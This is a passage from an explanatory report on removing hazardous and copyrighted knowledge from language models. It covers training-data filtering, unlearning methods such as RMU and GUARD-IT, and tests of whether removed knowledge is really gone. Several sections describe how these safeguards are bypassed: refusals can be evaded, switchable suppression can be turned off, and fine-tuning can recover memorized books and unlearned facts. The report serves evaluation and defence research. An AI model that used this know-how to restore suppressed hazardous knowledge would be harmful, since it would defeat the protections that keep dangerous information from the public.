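They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with a main phase of 500 billion tokens of web pages and a final phase of 50 billion tokens that included more scientific papers and question-and-answer material. Their strong filter uses only the keyword stage and discards everything it flags, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. Their weak filter adds the classifier in the final phase, where it discarded 4.96%. The filtered and unfiltered models trained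 on the same number of tokens, so less training can't explain a lower score.

Even running both stages on all the data, and counting the work of building the classifier, added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

### What the filtered models knew

The table compares the unfiltered model with models trained using three versions of the filter. The hazard test uses WMDP's biology questions with the answer options hidden, and random guessing would score about 25%. MMLU is a general exam in 57 subjects, and the last column averages its score with those from three tests of language and common sense.

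| Filter | Hazard test, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong (keywords only) | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak (classifier added in the final phase) | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

All three filters reduced the model's performance to about chance, except on the multiple-choice versions, where it stayed above chance, as described in the previous section. O'Brien and colleagues report no observed harm to unrelated abilities, and the averages support this.

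Comparisons of these averages are also imprecise. Most of the weak filter's apparent gain comes from one test, predicting the last word of a story passage, where the model's score rose from 47% to 54%. Removing biology papers is unlikely to make a model that much better at this task, so chance differences between training runs may account for several points on a test and could easily hide a real loss of one or two points.

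The models were small and deliberately undertrained, whereas frontier models train on trillions of tokens. In tests, the keyword stage missed about 2% of the relevant documents. A filter with that miss rate would leave ten times as many of them in a dataset ten times the size, and a larger model may also learn more from each one. O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology, so we can't infer from their results whether the approach would work for computer security.

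The filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone gave them, in this case the abstracts of biology papers. The researchers point out that if a model can find such a passage with a search tool, a person could find it without the model, so the extra help is limited. This is a fair reply when the passage is easy to follow, but it is weaker when a beginner has the right paper and can't understand it, because explaining difficult text is one of the things models do best.

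The strongest argument for filtering is how long its effect lasts when someone retrains the model, which the section on hidden knowledge covers.

### Teaching the model falsehoods

Training a model on false versions of hazardous material might work better than leaving the material out, because the model would presumably have to unlearn the wrong answers before it could learn the right ones. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with errors. One version contained changes that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other distorted the papers heavily. They mixed the rewritten papers into the final phase of training.

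The false papers gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. They seemed to slow later relearning slightly, but they often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard questions. This surprised the researchers, because Anthropic had earlier changed models' beliefs with artificial documents. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the model familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess better on the test. They also suspect that the errors didn't add up to a consistent set of false beliefs because Claude had rewritten each paper separately.

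If the first explanation is right, the higher scores don't mean that the models had become more dangerous. But a developer who relied on the same test couldn't tell whether they had.

### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering has a mixed record outside biology. Two other research groups trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text. They found that, after safety training, these models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. The groups suggested that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

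O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this holds for propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as being insulting or complying with a harmful request. A model doesn't need rare information to insult someone. It has seen the words in novels, arguments and film scripts, and it can combine them even if a filter has removed the worst examples. Scientific and engineering knowledge is precise, and a model that has never seen the relevant details can't supply them, however compliant it is.

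This hypothesis fits the results, but none of these studies set out to test it directly. Rathi and Radford provide some indirect support. They tried to remove medical knowledge from small models by filtering the training data, then trained the models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. One model, whose training data had individual medical tokens replaced with a placeholder, was easier to train this way because it knew less medicine. It refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions.

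Their explanation is that a filtered model only has to detect unfamiliar material to refuse medical questions. Toxic text is harder to detect this way because its words are familiar from other contexts. But the filtered models were bad at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily have them refuse one and discuss the other. And a model filtered by whole documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

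Cyber skill fits neither category well. If the hypothesis is right, filtering would remove facts about particular attack tools but would work much less well on the ability to find bugs, which comes from an enormous amount of ordinary code.

### Finer filters and removable parts

Rathi and Radford also tested whether filtering becomes less effective as models grow. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered data and compared their compute with what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The unfiltered model would need about 7,000 times less compute to match the largest model filtered by token, and about 30 times less to match the largest one filtered by whole document. Both gaps grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The only drawback Rathi and Radford noticed on multiple-choice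 tests was a slight loss in biology from token filtering.

To filter tokens, a developer needs a program that classifies each one in context, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford first labeled tokens in a sample of documents using a tool for interpreting a model's internal activity, then trained a small classifier on those labels. The labels were imperfect, but Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could work if they set it to remove more text and used enough compute in training.

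These results are encouraging, but they don't resolve O'Brien's worry that filtering won't hold up as capabilities improve. The largest model tested was tiny by current standards, and a model of that size can't work out much medicine from the biology that remains. O'Brien also worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution even though people can still supply the missing knowledge themselves.

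Other researchers let the model learn the hazardous material but try to control where the network stores it. In gradient routing, the training program confines the weight changes caused by flagged text to one part of the network, which the developer can delete afterwards. Rathi and Radford note that this should handle labelling mistakes better, because in principle the model learns to send similar unlabelled text to the same part. Anthropic's experiment with deletable groups of neurons, described earlier, uses the same idea. The approach is attractive in practice because one training run can yield both a full model and a restricted one.

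*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) goes further and deletes nothing. Its method trains the model to refuse hazardous questions unless a special marker is present, which the developer's software inserts and an ordinary user can't. This keeps the knowledge available to approved users. But the method only suppresses the knowledge, and the paper acknowledges the risk if someone gets around the marker. The method would do little to protect an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model can insert the marker themselves.

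### What developers have disclosed

By August 2025, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues complain that none of them said precisely what they had removed, how they had found it, how much there was or how they had checked the result.

That month, Anthropic published the experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier, in which filtering lowered a model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%.

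Much of the gap between this result and the far more impressive one in *Deep Ignorance* comes from the choice of test. On WMDP's original four-option biology questions, the model trained with O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter kept about 54% of its above-chance score, compared with about 67% for Anthropic's. The comparison is rough because the subjects, datasets and models were different. Chen and colleagues don't say whether Anthropic used the filter for any Claude model it has released.

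OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, using the filters it had built for GPT-4o, according to the *gpt-oss* model card. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), also from OpenAI, adds that the company cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet, as noted earlier, gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3% on WMDP's biology questions, higher than GPT-4. OpenAI's filter may have targeted material more dangerous than what WMDP covers, and the score might have been higher without it. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI has not released an unfiltered version. But the filter clearly didn't produce the kind of ignorance that O'Brien and colleagues measured.

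The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has helped developers build such filters. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that the nonprofit supplied training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which went directly into several developers' designs. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filters on prompts and outputs switched off. The models beat every expert score on its tests of biology and biosecurity knowledge, so they had expert-level knowledge despite any filtering of their training data.

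Other companies have done less. Reflection AI, which released its Beam model in November 2026, removed duplicates and near duplicates to reduce memorization. It also removed personal data and sexual content, and it lists filters for individual harms as future work. By the earlier reasoning, deduplication does much more to protect authors than to protect people from hazardous knowledge. The developers of the biological sequence models Evo 2 and ESM3-open were more specific than any of these companies, stating which groups of viruses or viral proteins they had left out.

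Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep their training methods secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, 2025). A company that published exactly what it had filtered would reveal a good deal about what it had collected. The lawsuits that pushed researchers to measure memorization may therefore be making it harder for them to evaluate hazard filters.

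### The cost to legitimate work

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone who uses the model, including people who need it for ordinary medicine. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 35 million of some 410 million web documents. Its keyword list included terms as general as "bioinformatics", the use of computers to analyze biological data, and "microcephaly", an unusually small head in a baby. In tests on labelled documents, the keywords caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% to 58% of the documents they flagged were hazardous.

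The real proportion was probably lower, since hazardous documents are much rarer on the web than in those tests. When O'Brien and colleagues ran the classifier with a cutoff of 50%, it discarded only 0.94% of the web documents, or about one in nine of those the keywords had flagged. They trained and released a model with this lighter filter but didn't include it in their main tests. That model could help show how much of the discarded biology a developer can safely put back.

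Their tests also don't show what a virologist would lose from filtering. To check that the models still knew harmless biology, the researchers used school and college questions but left out virology and medical genetics, because those overlap with WMDP. That makes sense for measuring unrelated knowledge, but filtering is most likely to do damage in the omitted subjects. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues that advanced biological capabilities can help experts identify emerging threats earlier and develop countermeasures. Two months earlier, the company had introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. A company that sells such a model has an obvious reason not to filter biology out of every model it trains.

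O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the drawback of filtering for closed models. They found that a filtered model can still use information supplied in its context. This is a weakness of filtering, but it would also let a developer connect the model to a database of sensitive biology only when a trusted researcher logs in.

The same arrangement could give approved security staff reports on known software flaws. It helps less with finding new ones, a skill that defenders need as much as attackers do and that a model can't look up.

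Filters can also be used for censorship. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that keyword lists can remove particular facts or historical events as easily as hazardous biology, and that classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. If someone filters a public dataset this way, every developer who trains on it may inherit the gaps without knowing. This is a reason for developers to disclose what they filter, at least by subject, although a detailed list of dangerous topics would itself be sensitive.

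Filtering mistakes are also expensive to correct. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models under a $476,000 computing contract, and those models were far from the frontier. A developer who learns after training that a filter missed something or removed too much has to pay for another run or try to change the existing model.

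## Removing or suppressing knowledge after training

If unlearning works, it can correct a finished model with far less computation than training required. Meta used more than 184,000 GPU-hours to train the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Eldan and Russinovich (2023) reported in *Who's Harry Potter?* that they had made the model forget Harry Potter in about one GPU-hour.

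Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model on a forget set and a retain set. Researchers developed many of these methods for private or copyrighted text and later applied them to hazardous knowledge.

### Running training backwards

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which adjusts the model's weights to increase its error on the forget set. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce error, which is small when the model gives the correct token a high probability.

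This does a lot of unintended damage, because most words in a novel have little to do with its subject. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of a line in which Harry Potter introduces himself with "My name is". Anyone who understands English can guess the next word. Penalizing the model for guessing it correctly makes the model worse at handling the phrase but removes little of its knowledge of the book.

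Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, which is 0.1 at a probability of 90%, 4.6 at 1% and 13.8 at one in a million. This error has no upper limit, so the method keeps changing the model even after it would almost never produce the text. *Distinguishable Deletion* adds that gradient ascent makes the listed tokens less likely without controlling which tokens replace them, so the model may start writing gibberish or inventing answers.

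Gradient difference adds the retain set to limit the damage. Training then tries to minimize

loss = −(error on the forget set) + λ × (error on the retain set)

The minus sign rewards errors on the forget set, and the second term penalizes errors on the retain set. The developer chooses λ, the weight on the retain set. If λ is too low, the model may break, and if it is too high, the model may forget very little.

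Finding a good balance takes trial and error. *UnlearningSoup* shows that the loss can keep improving while the model gets better and then worse, so the developer can't tell from the loss when to stop. In its main illustration, finding good settings took up to seven training runs, and those settings didn't work for a different model or dataset, which required six more runs.

Preference-based methods adapt a technique used to train chatbots, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. For unlearning, the answer from the forget set serves as the worse one, and a refusal such as "I don't know" often serves as the better one. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, uses only the worse answers. It resembles gradient ascent, but its effect weakens as an answer's probability falls below its level in the original model, so the model breaks down more slowly. *Distinguishable Deletion*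 still classes these methods as variants of gradient ascent. They make particular answers less likely, but the same knowledge may support many other answers.

### The model that forgot Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich, who worked at Microsoft, estimated what a model that had never read the books would predict for each token in them. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 to make those predictions instead.

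In "Who's Harry Potter?", Eldan and Russinovich combined two estimates of what a model would predict if it had never read the books. For the first, they trained a copy of the model further on the books, until it continued "The scar on his" with "forehead" even when nothing else in the prompt suggested Harry Potter. Tokens that became more likely were probably specific to the books, so they lowered those tokens' scores. For the second, they had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They put the replacements into the text, recorded what the original model predicted next, and trained it to make the same predictions for the real text.

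The unlearning appeared to work well. Beforehand, the model gave "magic" a 22% probability as the next word after "Harry Potter studies". After 120 training steps, the probability was zero to four decimal places. Asked who Harry Potter was, the model now described a British actor, writer and director. Its score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. None of its scores on seven general tests fell by more than 2.6 percentage points.

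This was closer to hazard containment than to a copyright takedown, because it targeted facts as well as wording. About a third of the forget set was artificial blog posts, discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about the books. In the paper, Eldan and Russinovich describe also forgetting the Wikipedia article on Harry Potter as an unwanted side effect. But Microsoft's page for the model lists knowledge from Wikipedia among the things erased.

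### What evaluators still found

Eldan and Russinovich had noticed a few leaks themselves. When they asked for a list of fictional schools, for example, the model included Hogwarts. They released the model so that others could look for more.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) describes one such search. The researchers divided the first four books into about 1,000 passages and found 188 that looked almost as familiar to the unlearned model as to the original. They gave the unlearned model the first 200 words of each and had GPT-4 compare its continuations with the real story. For 10 of the 188 passages, GPT-4 rated the similarity at least four out of five.

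The researchers also asked the model questions about the books. It correctly named Hagrid's giant spider, Aragog. It also correctly described "Alohomora" as a spell that unlocks doors, but attributed it to a different series by a different author. The security specialist Adam Shostack reported a similar answer in *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog. The model correctly defined a "muggle" as a person without magical abilities in the Harry Potter books, but attributed the books to Terry Pratchett.

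In these answers, unlearning had damaged the model's knowledge of where a fact came from but not its knowledge of the fact itself. That might leave an author worse off, because they lose the credit. It would not help with hazardous knowledge, because a correct procedure is just as dangerous when attributed to the wrong source.

These examples don't show how much the model remembered overall, because the researchers had deliberately looked for failures. Lynch, Guo and colleagues tested the model more systematically in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). They confirmed that its familiarity score was lower than the original model's, by 77% in their version of the test. The score also stayed lower than the original's when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. Telling the original model to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter had less effect.

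But Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity test favored the method, because a model scored highly by using terms from the books, which the fine-tuning had taught it to avoid. When they asked trivia questions instead, the unlearned model did better than the original on short answers and nearly as well on questions with two options. They also trained a simple program to pick the right option from the model's internal activity, and for easy questions it worked equally well on both models. The next section covers how people recover such hidden knowledge.

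Unlearning also unintentionally removed some of the model's knowledge of related subjects, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. The model still retained much of the knowledge it was supposed to lose.

Eldan and Russinovich warned that non-fiction might be harder to remove. Their dictionary depended on the books' many invented names, whereas a textbook has fewer distinctive terms and more abstract ideas. The method would presumably work especially poorly on a laboratory manual, because replacing technical terms with generic ones could change what the instructions mean.

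### Taking down news articles

Wei and colleagues' takedown benchmark, CoTaEval, compares unlearning with other ways to stop copying, such as instructions to the model and filters that act while it writes. It covers CNN news articles and book chapters, and includes cases where the model has memorized the text and cases where a search tool has put the text in its prompt.

CoTaEval compares the model's output with the original text using eight measures, which range from exact matches to similar meaning. It also measures the model's speed, general ability, and knowledge of facts from both the texts it should not reproduce and similar texts that nobody asked to block.

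Unlearning applies only to memorized text, and Wei and colleagues tested that case only on news articles. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 on the articles to make sure it had memorized them. For books, CoTaEval checks knowledge by asking the model to summarize a chapter included in the prompt, so a tester couldn't tell whether copied words came from the prompt or from memory.

The table shows results for four unlearning methods. The win rate is how often a method reduced copying more than another randomly chosen method did. The two columns on facts show how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones, out of 100. KL minimization is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set.

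| Method | Win rate | Facts, blocked articles | Facts, other articles | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No takedown | 19.6% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 25.8 | 27.9% |
| Gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 16.2 | 15.8% |
| KL minimization | 61.4% | 16.9 | 15.9 | 17.6% |
| Preference optimization | 66.2% | 28.3 | 24.7 | 33.1% |

Preference optimization had the highest win rate of any method tested, but the model lost 30% of its score on facts from the blocked articles, and its conversation score fell from 4.7 to 2.4 out of 10. Gradient difference and KL minimization were worse. They left the model with MMLU scores below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer.

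No method, including the instructions and filters covered in the section on serving models, did well on every measure. The test may be a little unfair to unlearning, since fine-tuning on the articles had already lowered the model's MMLU score from 48.2% to 35.3%. A less degraded model might have kept more of its abilities after unlearning.

The losses on the other articles matter most for hazardous knowledge. The model's knowledge of those articles, which the methods were not meant to remove, fell by at least as much as its knowledge of the blocked ones. The methods seem to have made the model worse at answering questions about news in general, whereas containment requires a targeted loss.

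Unlike CoTaEval, the MUSE benchmark counts forgetting facts as a success, as *EvoMU* (2026) explains. For its knowledge test, *MUSE* (2024) had GPT-4 write questions that can't be answered from common knowledge alone, each with a short answer copied from the text. A model that forgot every fact in a news article would therefore do well on MUSE and badly on CoTaEval.

But MUSE also tests whether the model keeps closely related knowledge. According to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), the forget set for books contains the *Harry Potter* novels, while the retain set comes from a fan website about the same fictional world. The simplest methods can't remove one and keep the other. *GROM* (2026) reports that gradient ascent and gradient difference reduced the model's score on the fan material to zero or almost zero.

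### Disrupting the model's internal representations

The Center for AI Safety designed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) specifically for hazardous knowledge. RMU interferes with how the model processes a subject, rather than making particular answers less likely.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. RMU changes the activations in four steps:

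1. Choose a random direction, meaning a random list of numbers, and keep it fixed.
2. Run hazardous text through the model and measure how far the activations at one layer are from a large multiple of that random list.
3. Run harmless text through the model and measure how far the activations at the same layer are from those of the original model.
4. Adjust the weights to make both distances smaller, then repeat with more text.

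After enough training, hazardous text produces large, meaningless activations that the later layers can't use, while harmless text produces nearly the same activations as before. RMU changes the weights in only three layers, and the Center acknowledges that the method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

Circuit breaking is a similar method that usually trains on examples of harmful answers. It trains the model to make its activations for those answers as unrelated as possible to the original model's, while keeping its activations for harmless text close to the original's. The aim is to prevent a model that starts writing a harmful answer from continuing it sensibly.

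The Center tested RMU on three open-weight models. The table gives scores before and after, as percentages.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

These results were much better than those of earlier methods. Of three alternatives tested on Zephyr-7B, the one that lowered the biology score most still left it at 43.8%, and the model could barely hold a conversation afterwards. With RMU, the model's conversation score fell only from 7.33 to 7.10.

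The biology scores may even be too low. All three are below the 39.9% that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model scored on the same questions, which suggests some damage as well as forgetting.

### Later results on WMDP

By 2026, several methods could lower Zephyr-7B's biology score to about chance. *Distinguishable Deletion* compared them, along with its own method, EUA. EUA trains the model to have no confident answer to questions about the forget set, then replaces the model's response with a refusal when it detects that lack of confidence.

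| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Gradient difference | 27.4% | 26.6% | 44.4% |
| NPO | 26.5% | 30.7% | 50.1% |
| RMU | 25.6% | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| EUA | 25.7% | 27.4% | 52.6% |

The biology scores no longer distinguish these methods, since even gradient difference comes close to 25%. The methods differ more in how much general ability the model loses. EUA preserved the most, but its lead over NPO and RMU on MMLU is about as large as the margin of error.

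RMU lowered the model's MMLU score by about nine points in this comparison, but by only one point in the Center's own tests on a version of the same model. It lowered the biology score further here too, so the settings were probably more aggressive. Researchers presenting a new method also have less reason to find the best settings for competing ones. A developer therefore can't determine from any single published figure how much RMU reduces general performance.

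*Distinguishable Deletion* also tested the methods on MUSE, where EUA eliminated both copying and knowledge of the *Harry Potter* novels. But the model lost about a quarter of its score on the related fan material, compared with a tenth of its MMLU score in the hazard test. MMLU averages over many unrelated subjects, whereas MUSE measures damage close to the target, where we would expect it.

### A near-chance score with the same weights

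Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, reduced Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP cyber questions from 43.10% to 26.47% without changing the model's weights. Its MMLU score barely fell, from 58.90% to 58.05%. Both results are slightly better than RMU's.

The GUARD-IT method changes a model's activations while the model is running. The developer first sorts the forget set into groups of similar texts and records the model's average activations for each group. When a user asks a question, a small separate program checks whether it resembles any of the groups. If it doesn't, the model answers normally. If it does, the software turns one layer's activations away from that group's average, and the remaining layers process the changed activations.

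Changing the activations made the correct answer less probable, as if the knowledge had been partly removed. Turani and colleagues also tried a version that used the same check but only added an instruction to refuse. The model then withheld the answer, but the correct answer remained about as probable as before.

But the knowledge is still in the weights. The same weights scored 26.47% with GUARD-IT on and 43.10% with it off, and anyone who turns it off gets the original model back. Turani and colleagues acknowledge this and intend the method for closed models.

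A WMDP score therefore measures the model together with any software that alters how it runs, so it can't show whether the weights contain the knowledge. A model that never learned about computer security, one altered by RMU and one running GUARD-IT could all score 26%, but someone who obtained the weights would have very different access to that knowledge in each case.

For a closed model, leaving the weights unchanged has advantages. Copyright complaints and discoveries of new hazards arrive over time, and repeatedly fine-tuning a model to address them can degrade it. Turani and colleagues simulated ten successive removal requests about invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. GUARD-IT's results stayed stable, while half of the combinations of other methods and model sizes had failed completely by the tenth request. The developer can also cancel a request later, which is difficult after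 changing the weights.

GUARD-IT depends on recognizing the subject of a question. In a test on TOFU, the check caught 86% of the questions it was meant to catch and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. The 14% it missed went to the unmodified model. That miss rate may be acceptable for questions about a novelist's biography, but it is a serious problem if the questions are about a dangerous procedure.

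### From lost facts to lost neighbours

On the news part of MUSE, a model trained without the articles scored 33.1 on questions about them, presumably because it could guess some answers or had learned the facts elsewhere. A model trained on the articles scored only 0.7 with GUARD-IT, so it had lost facts that the publisher doesn't own and that it would have known anyway. That is more than a publisher needs, but it would be an excellent result for biosecurity if the facts were hazardous.

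Removing hazardous knowledge can damage related legitimate knowledge. Zephyr-7B, for example, got worse at ordinary virology and computer security after RMU. Fulfilling a copyright owner's request might leave a chatbot worse at answering questions about the news, which is annoying but rarely important. The losses after RMU could matter much more to a doctor or someone securing a hospital's computers.

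The retain set is supposed to protect this knowledge, but it is harder to choose for a hazardous subject. Other publishers' articles are an obvious retain set when removing one news publisher's articles, but in biology the texts most worth preserving are also the closest to the material being removed. The Center used Wikipedia instead and encouraged other researchers to try the biology and computing retain sets it had not used.

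We know even less about the effect on programming. The WMDP experiments used multiple-choice exams and, in the Center's case, a general conversation test. A model could keep its scores on these tests and still become worse at finding and fixing software bugs.

### The case for using it anyway

The Center for AI Safety presents unlearning as "one piece of a larger sociotechnical solution", and the case for it is stronger when it is judged as one safeguard among several. Developers mainly rely on training models to refuse harmful requests, which leaves the knowledge available to anyone who can get around the refusals. An unlearned model should provide less hazardous information even when it fails to refuse. In a small experiment with one biology question and one cyber question, an automated attack that worked on the original Yi-34B produced only gibberish after unlearning with RMU.

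Two questions are far too few to show that a safeguard is secure. But a company that runs its own model doesn't need unlearning to be perfect, because it can also filter prompts and outputs and suspend suspicious accounts. If unlearning makes most hazardous answers useless, it reduces the harm from requests that get past those other measures.

The company also controls when to apply unlearning. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through a programming interface, which could bring hazardous knowledge back. The Center points out that the company can apply unlearning again after fine-tuning, just before it makes the model available. The Center also proposes giving approved professionals the original model, but this would require checking who they are and what they intend to do, which is difficult.

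Developers have none of these further chances to prevent misuse of an open-weight model. The Center argues that unlearning would still stop people from misusing the model as downloaded. It doesn't claim that RMU would stop them from restoring the removed knowledge through further training, and it left that problem to future research.

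## Testing whether knowledge is gone or only hidden

RMU roughly halved Zephyr-7B's score on hazardous biology, but anyone who downloads the model can train it further. If the score then goes back up, the extra training may have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights, or it may have taught the model the subject again. To tell these apart, a tester can train the model on material that doesn't contain the answers. If the answers come back anyway, the knowledge was still in the weights.

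*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) makes this precise with a question about the World Health Organization. The organization dates from 1948, but nobody could rule out 1949 from general knowledge. In a hypothetical world where the year was 1949, someone could train a model and make it unlearn the date in exactly the same way. If the unlearning really removes the fact, the weights in the two worlds should differ only by the ordinary randomness of training. Any systematic difference is a trace of the answer that someone may find a way to read.

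A failure to bring the answer back is much weaker evidence, as with a failed extraction, because another attempt might succeed.

### Books that came back after fine-tuning

Copyright researchers can apply this logic with little ambiguity. Training a model further on Haruki Murakami's books cannot teach it several hundred consecutive words of another author's book, so if the model then starts to recite such a passage, it had memorized it earlier.

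In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) ran roughly this experiment on three commercial-scale models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. (This is not the Liu group that deleted passages from training data.) They fine-tuned the models to turn plot summaries into prose, as a company selling a writing assistant might. They then tested them on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors, never testing a model on a book used to fine-tune it. Before fine-tuning, the models refused to write out long passages from such books, and GPT-4o never matched more than 26 consecutive words. After fine-tuning on Murakami alone, the models reproduced passages by more than 30 other authors, the longest over 460 words.

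When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels, the models reproduced about as much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as they had after fine-tuning on Murakami. After fine-tuning on machine-written stories, they reproduced far less, and GPT-4o produced almost no long passages. The researchers think this is because Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the models' original training data, and fine-tuning on familiar text reactivates what the models learned alongside it.

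To measure the effect, they generated 100 outputs for each passage of a book and counted every word of the book that fell inside a match of at least five words. They call the resulting percentage "coverage", but compute it very differently from the coverage in Cooper and colleagues' book study. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B both before and after chatbot training, so the two versions can be compared. Coverage reached 92.0% for the earlier version, but only 10.5% to 24.5% for the chatbot. Fine-tuning the chatbot on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Fine-tuning also recovered text from two French novels, although all the fine-tuning text was in English.

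### The dispute over five-word matches

Coverage in the three commercial-scale models reached 85% to 90% for some books, but Cooper argues that these headline figures are invalid. They count matches as short as five words, far below the usual minimum of 50 tokens. Each prompt also summarized the passage that the model was supposed to remember. In Cooper's invented example, the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a trip down to the marsh. A model that then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" has matched eight words of the imaginary book, but may only have rearranged the prompt.

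The study removed any five-word run that appeared in both the prompt and the output, but this doesn't catch words copied from the prompt in a different order. Cooper also found that 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model had coverage between 20% and 51% but no matching passage longer than 20 words. Cooper argues that the study needed to run the same test on books published after the models were trained. The study also didn't report its costs. Cooper estimates that generating the text for GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 for each of the 81 books, and produced only scattered fragments of books that anyone can buy.

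The paper's current version supplies some of what was missing, including a breakdown of coverage by the length of the match.

| Length of match | Share of coverage, fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors | Share of coverage, fine-tuned and tested on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

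This largely supports the first objection. Average coverage for other authors' books was 48.5%, but matches of 50 words or more make up only 5.6% of that, or about 2.7% of the text. Matches of 20 words or more cover about 5.7% of the text. The usual minimum for counting a match is about 37 words, so by that standard the models reproduced between 3% and 6% of the text on average, rather than nearly half.

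The current version also has two controls. Comparing pairs of unrelated books gave average coverage of 0.9%, so published prose rarely overlaps by accident. Comparing a book with the models' outputs for a different book gave 11.1%. Neither control uses a book published after training. They also don't test whether the summaries in the prompts leaked the book's text, because the first involves no prompts and the second used summaries of a different book. A separate analysis found almost no correlation between how much a summary resembled its passage and how much text the model reproduced. But it looked only at the longest match for each passage, so it doesn't rule out leaks as the source of shorter matches.

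Cooper still accepts the long passages as genuine, saying that a model could hardly assemble 200 words of exact text from a summary. Of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 39.9% came from a different part of the book than the one in the prompt, which is further evidence against leaks. Some books were far above the average, as in the earlier book study. For GPT-4o, matches of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and over 40% of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

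The main finding therefore applies to hazardous knowledge too. Training a model to refuse can leave what it memorized intact, and fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can make the model produce it again. Cooper's point about cost applies less well, because although a reader won't pay $140 for fragments of a novel, someone planning serious harm might well pay that or far more for a procedure that isn't on sale.

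### Unlearned facts

Hazardous knowledge has no fixed wording, so a tester can't detect it by looking for a 400-word match. Deeb and Roger instead looked for sets of facts where knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others. They used the years of twentieth-century events, groups of exam subjects with little in common, and a version of WMDP without the questions that overlapped or tested skills. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn each set, retrained it on four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest.

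After retraining, the model's accuracy on the remaining fifth was at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This was true for RMU, gradient difference and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger had limited the unlearning so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep, a loss a developer might tolerate. When they made the unlearning stronger in one experiment with RMU, letting that accuracy fall to 25%, retraining still brought back much of what the model was supposed to have forgotten.

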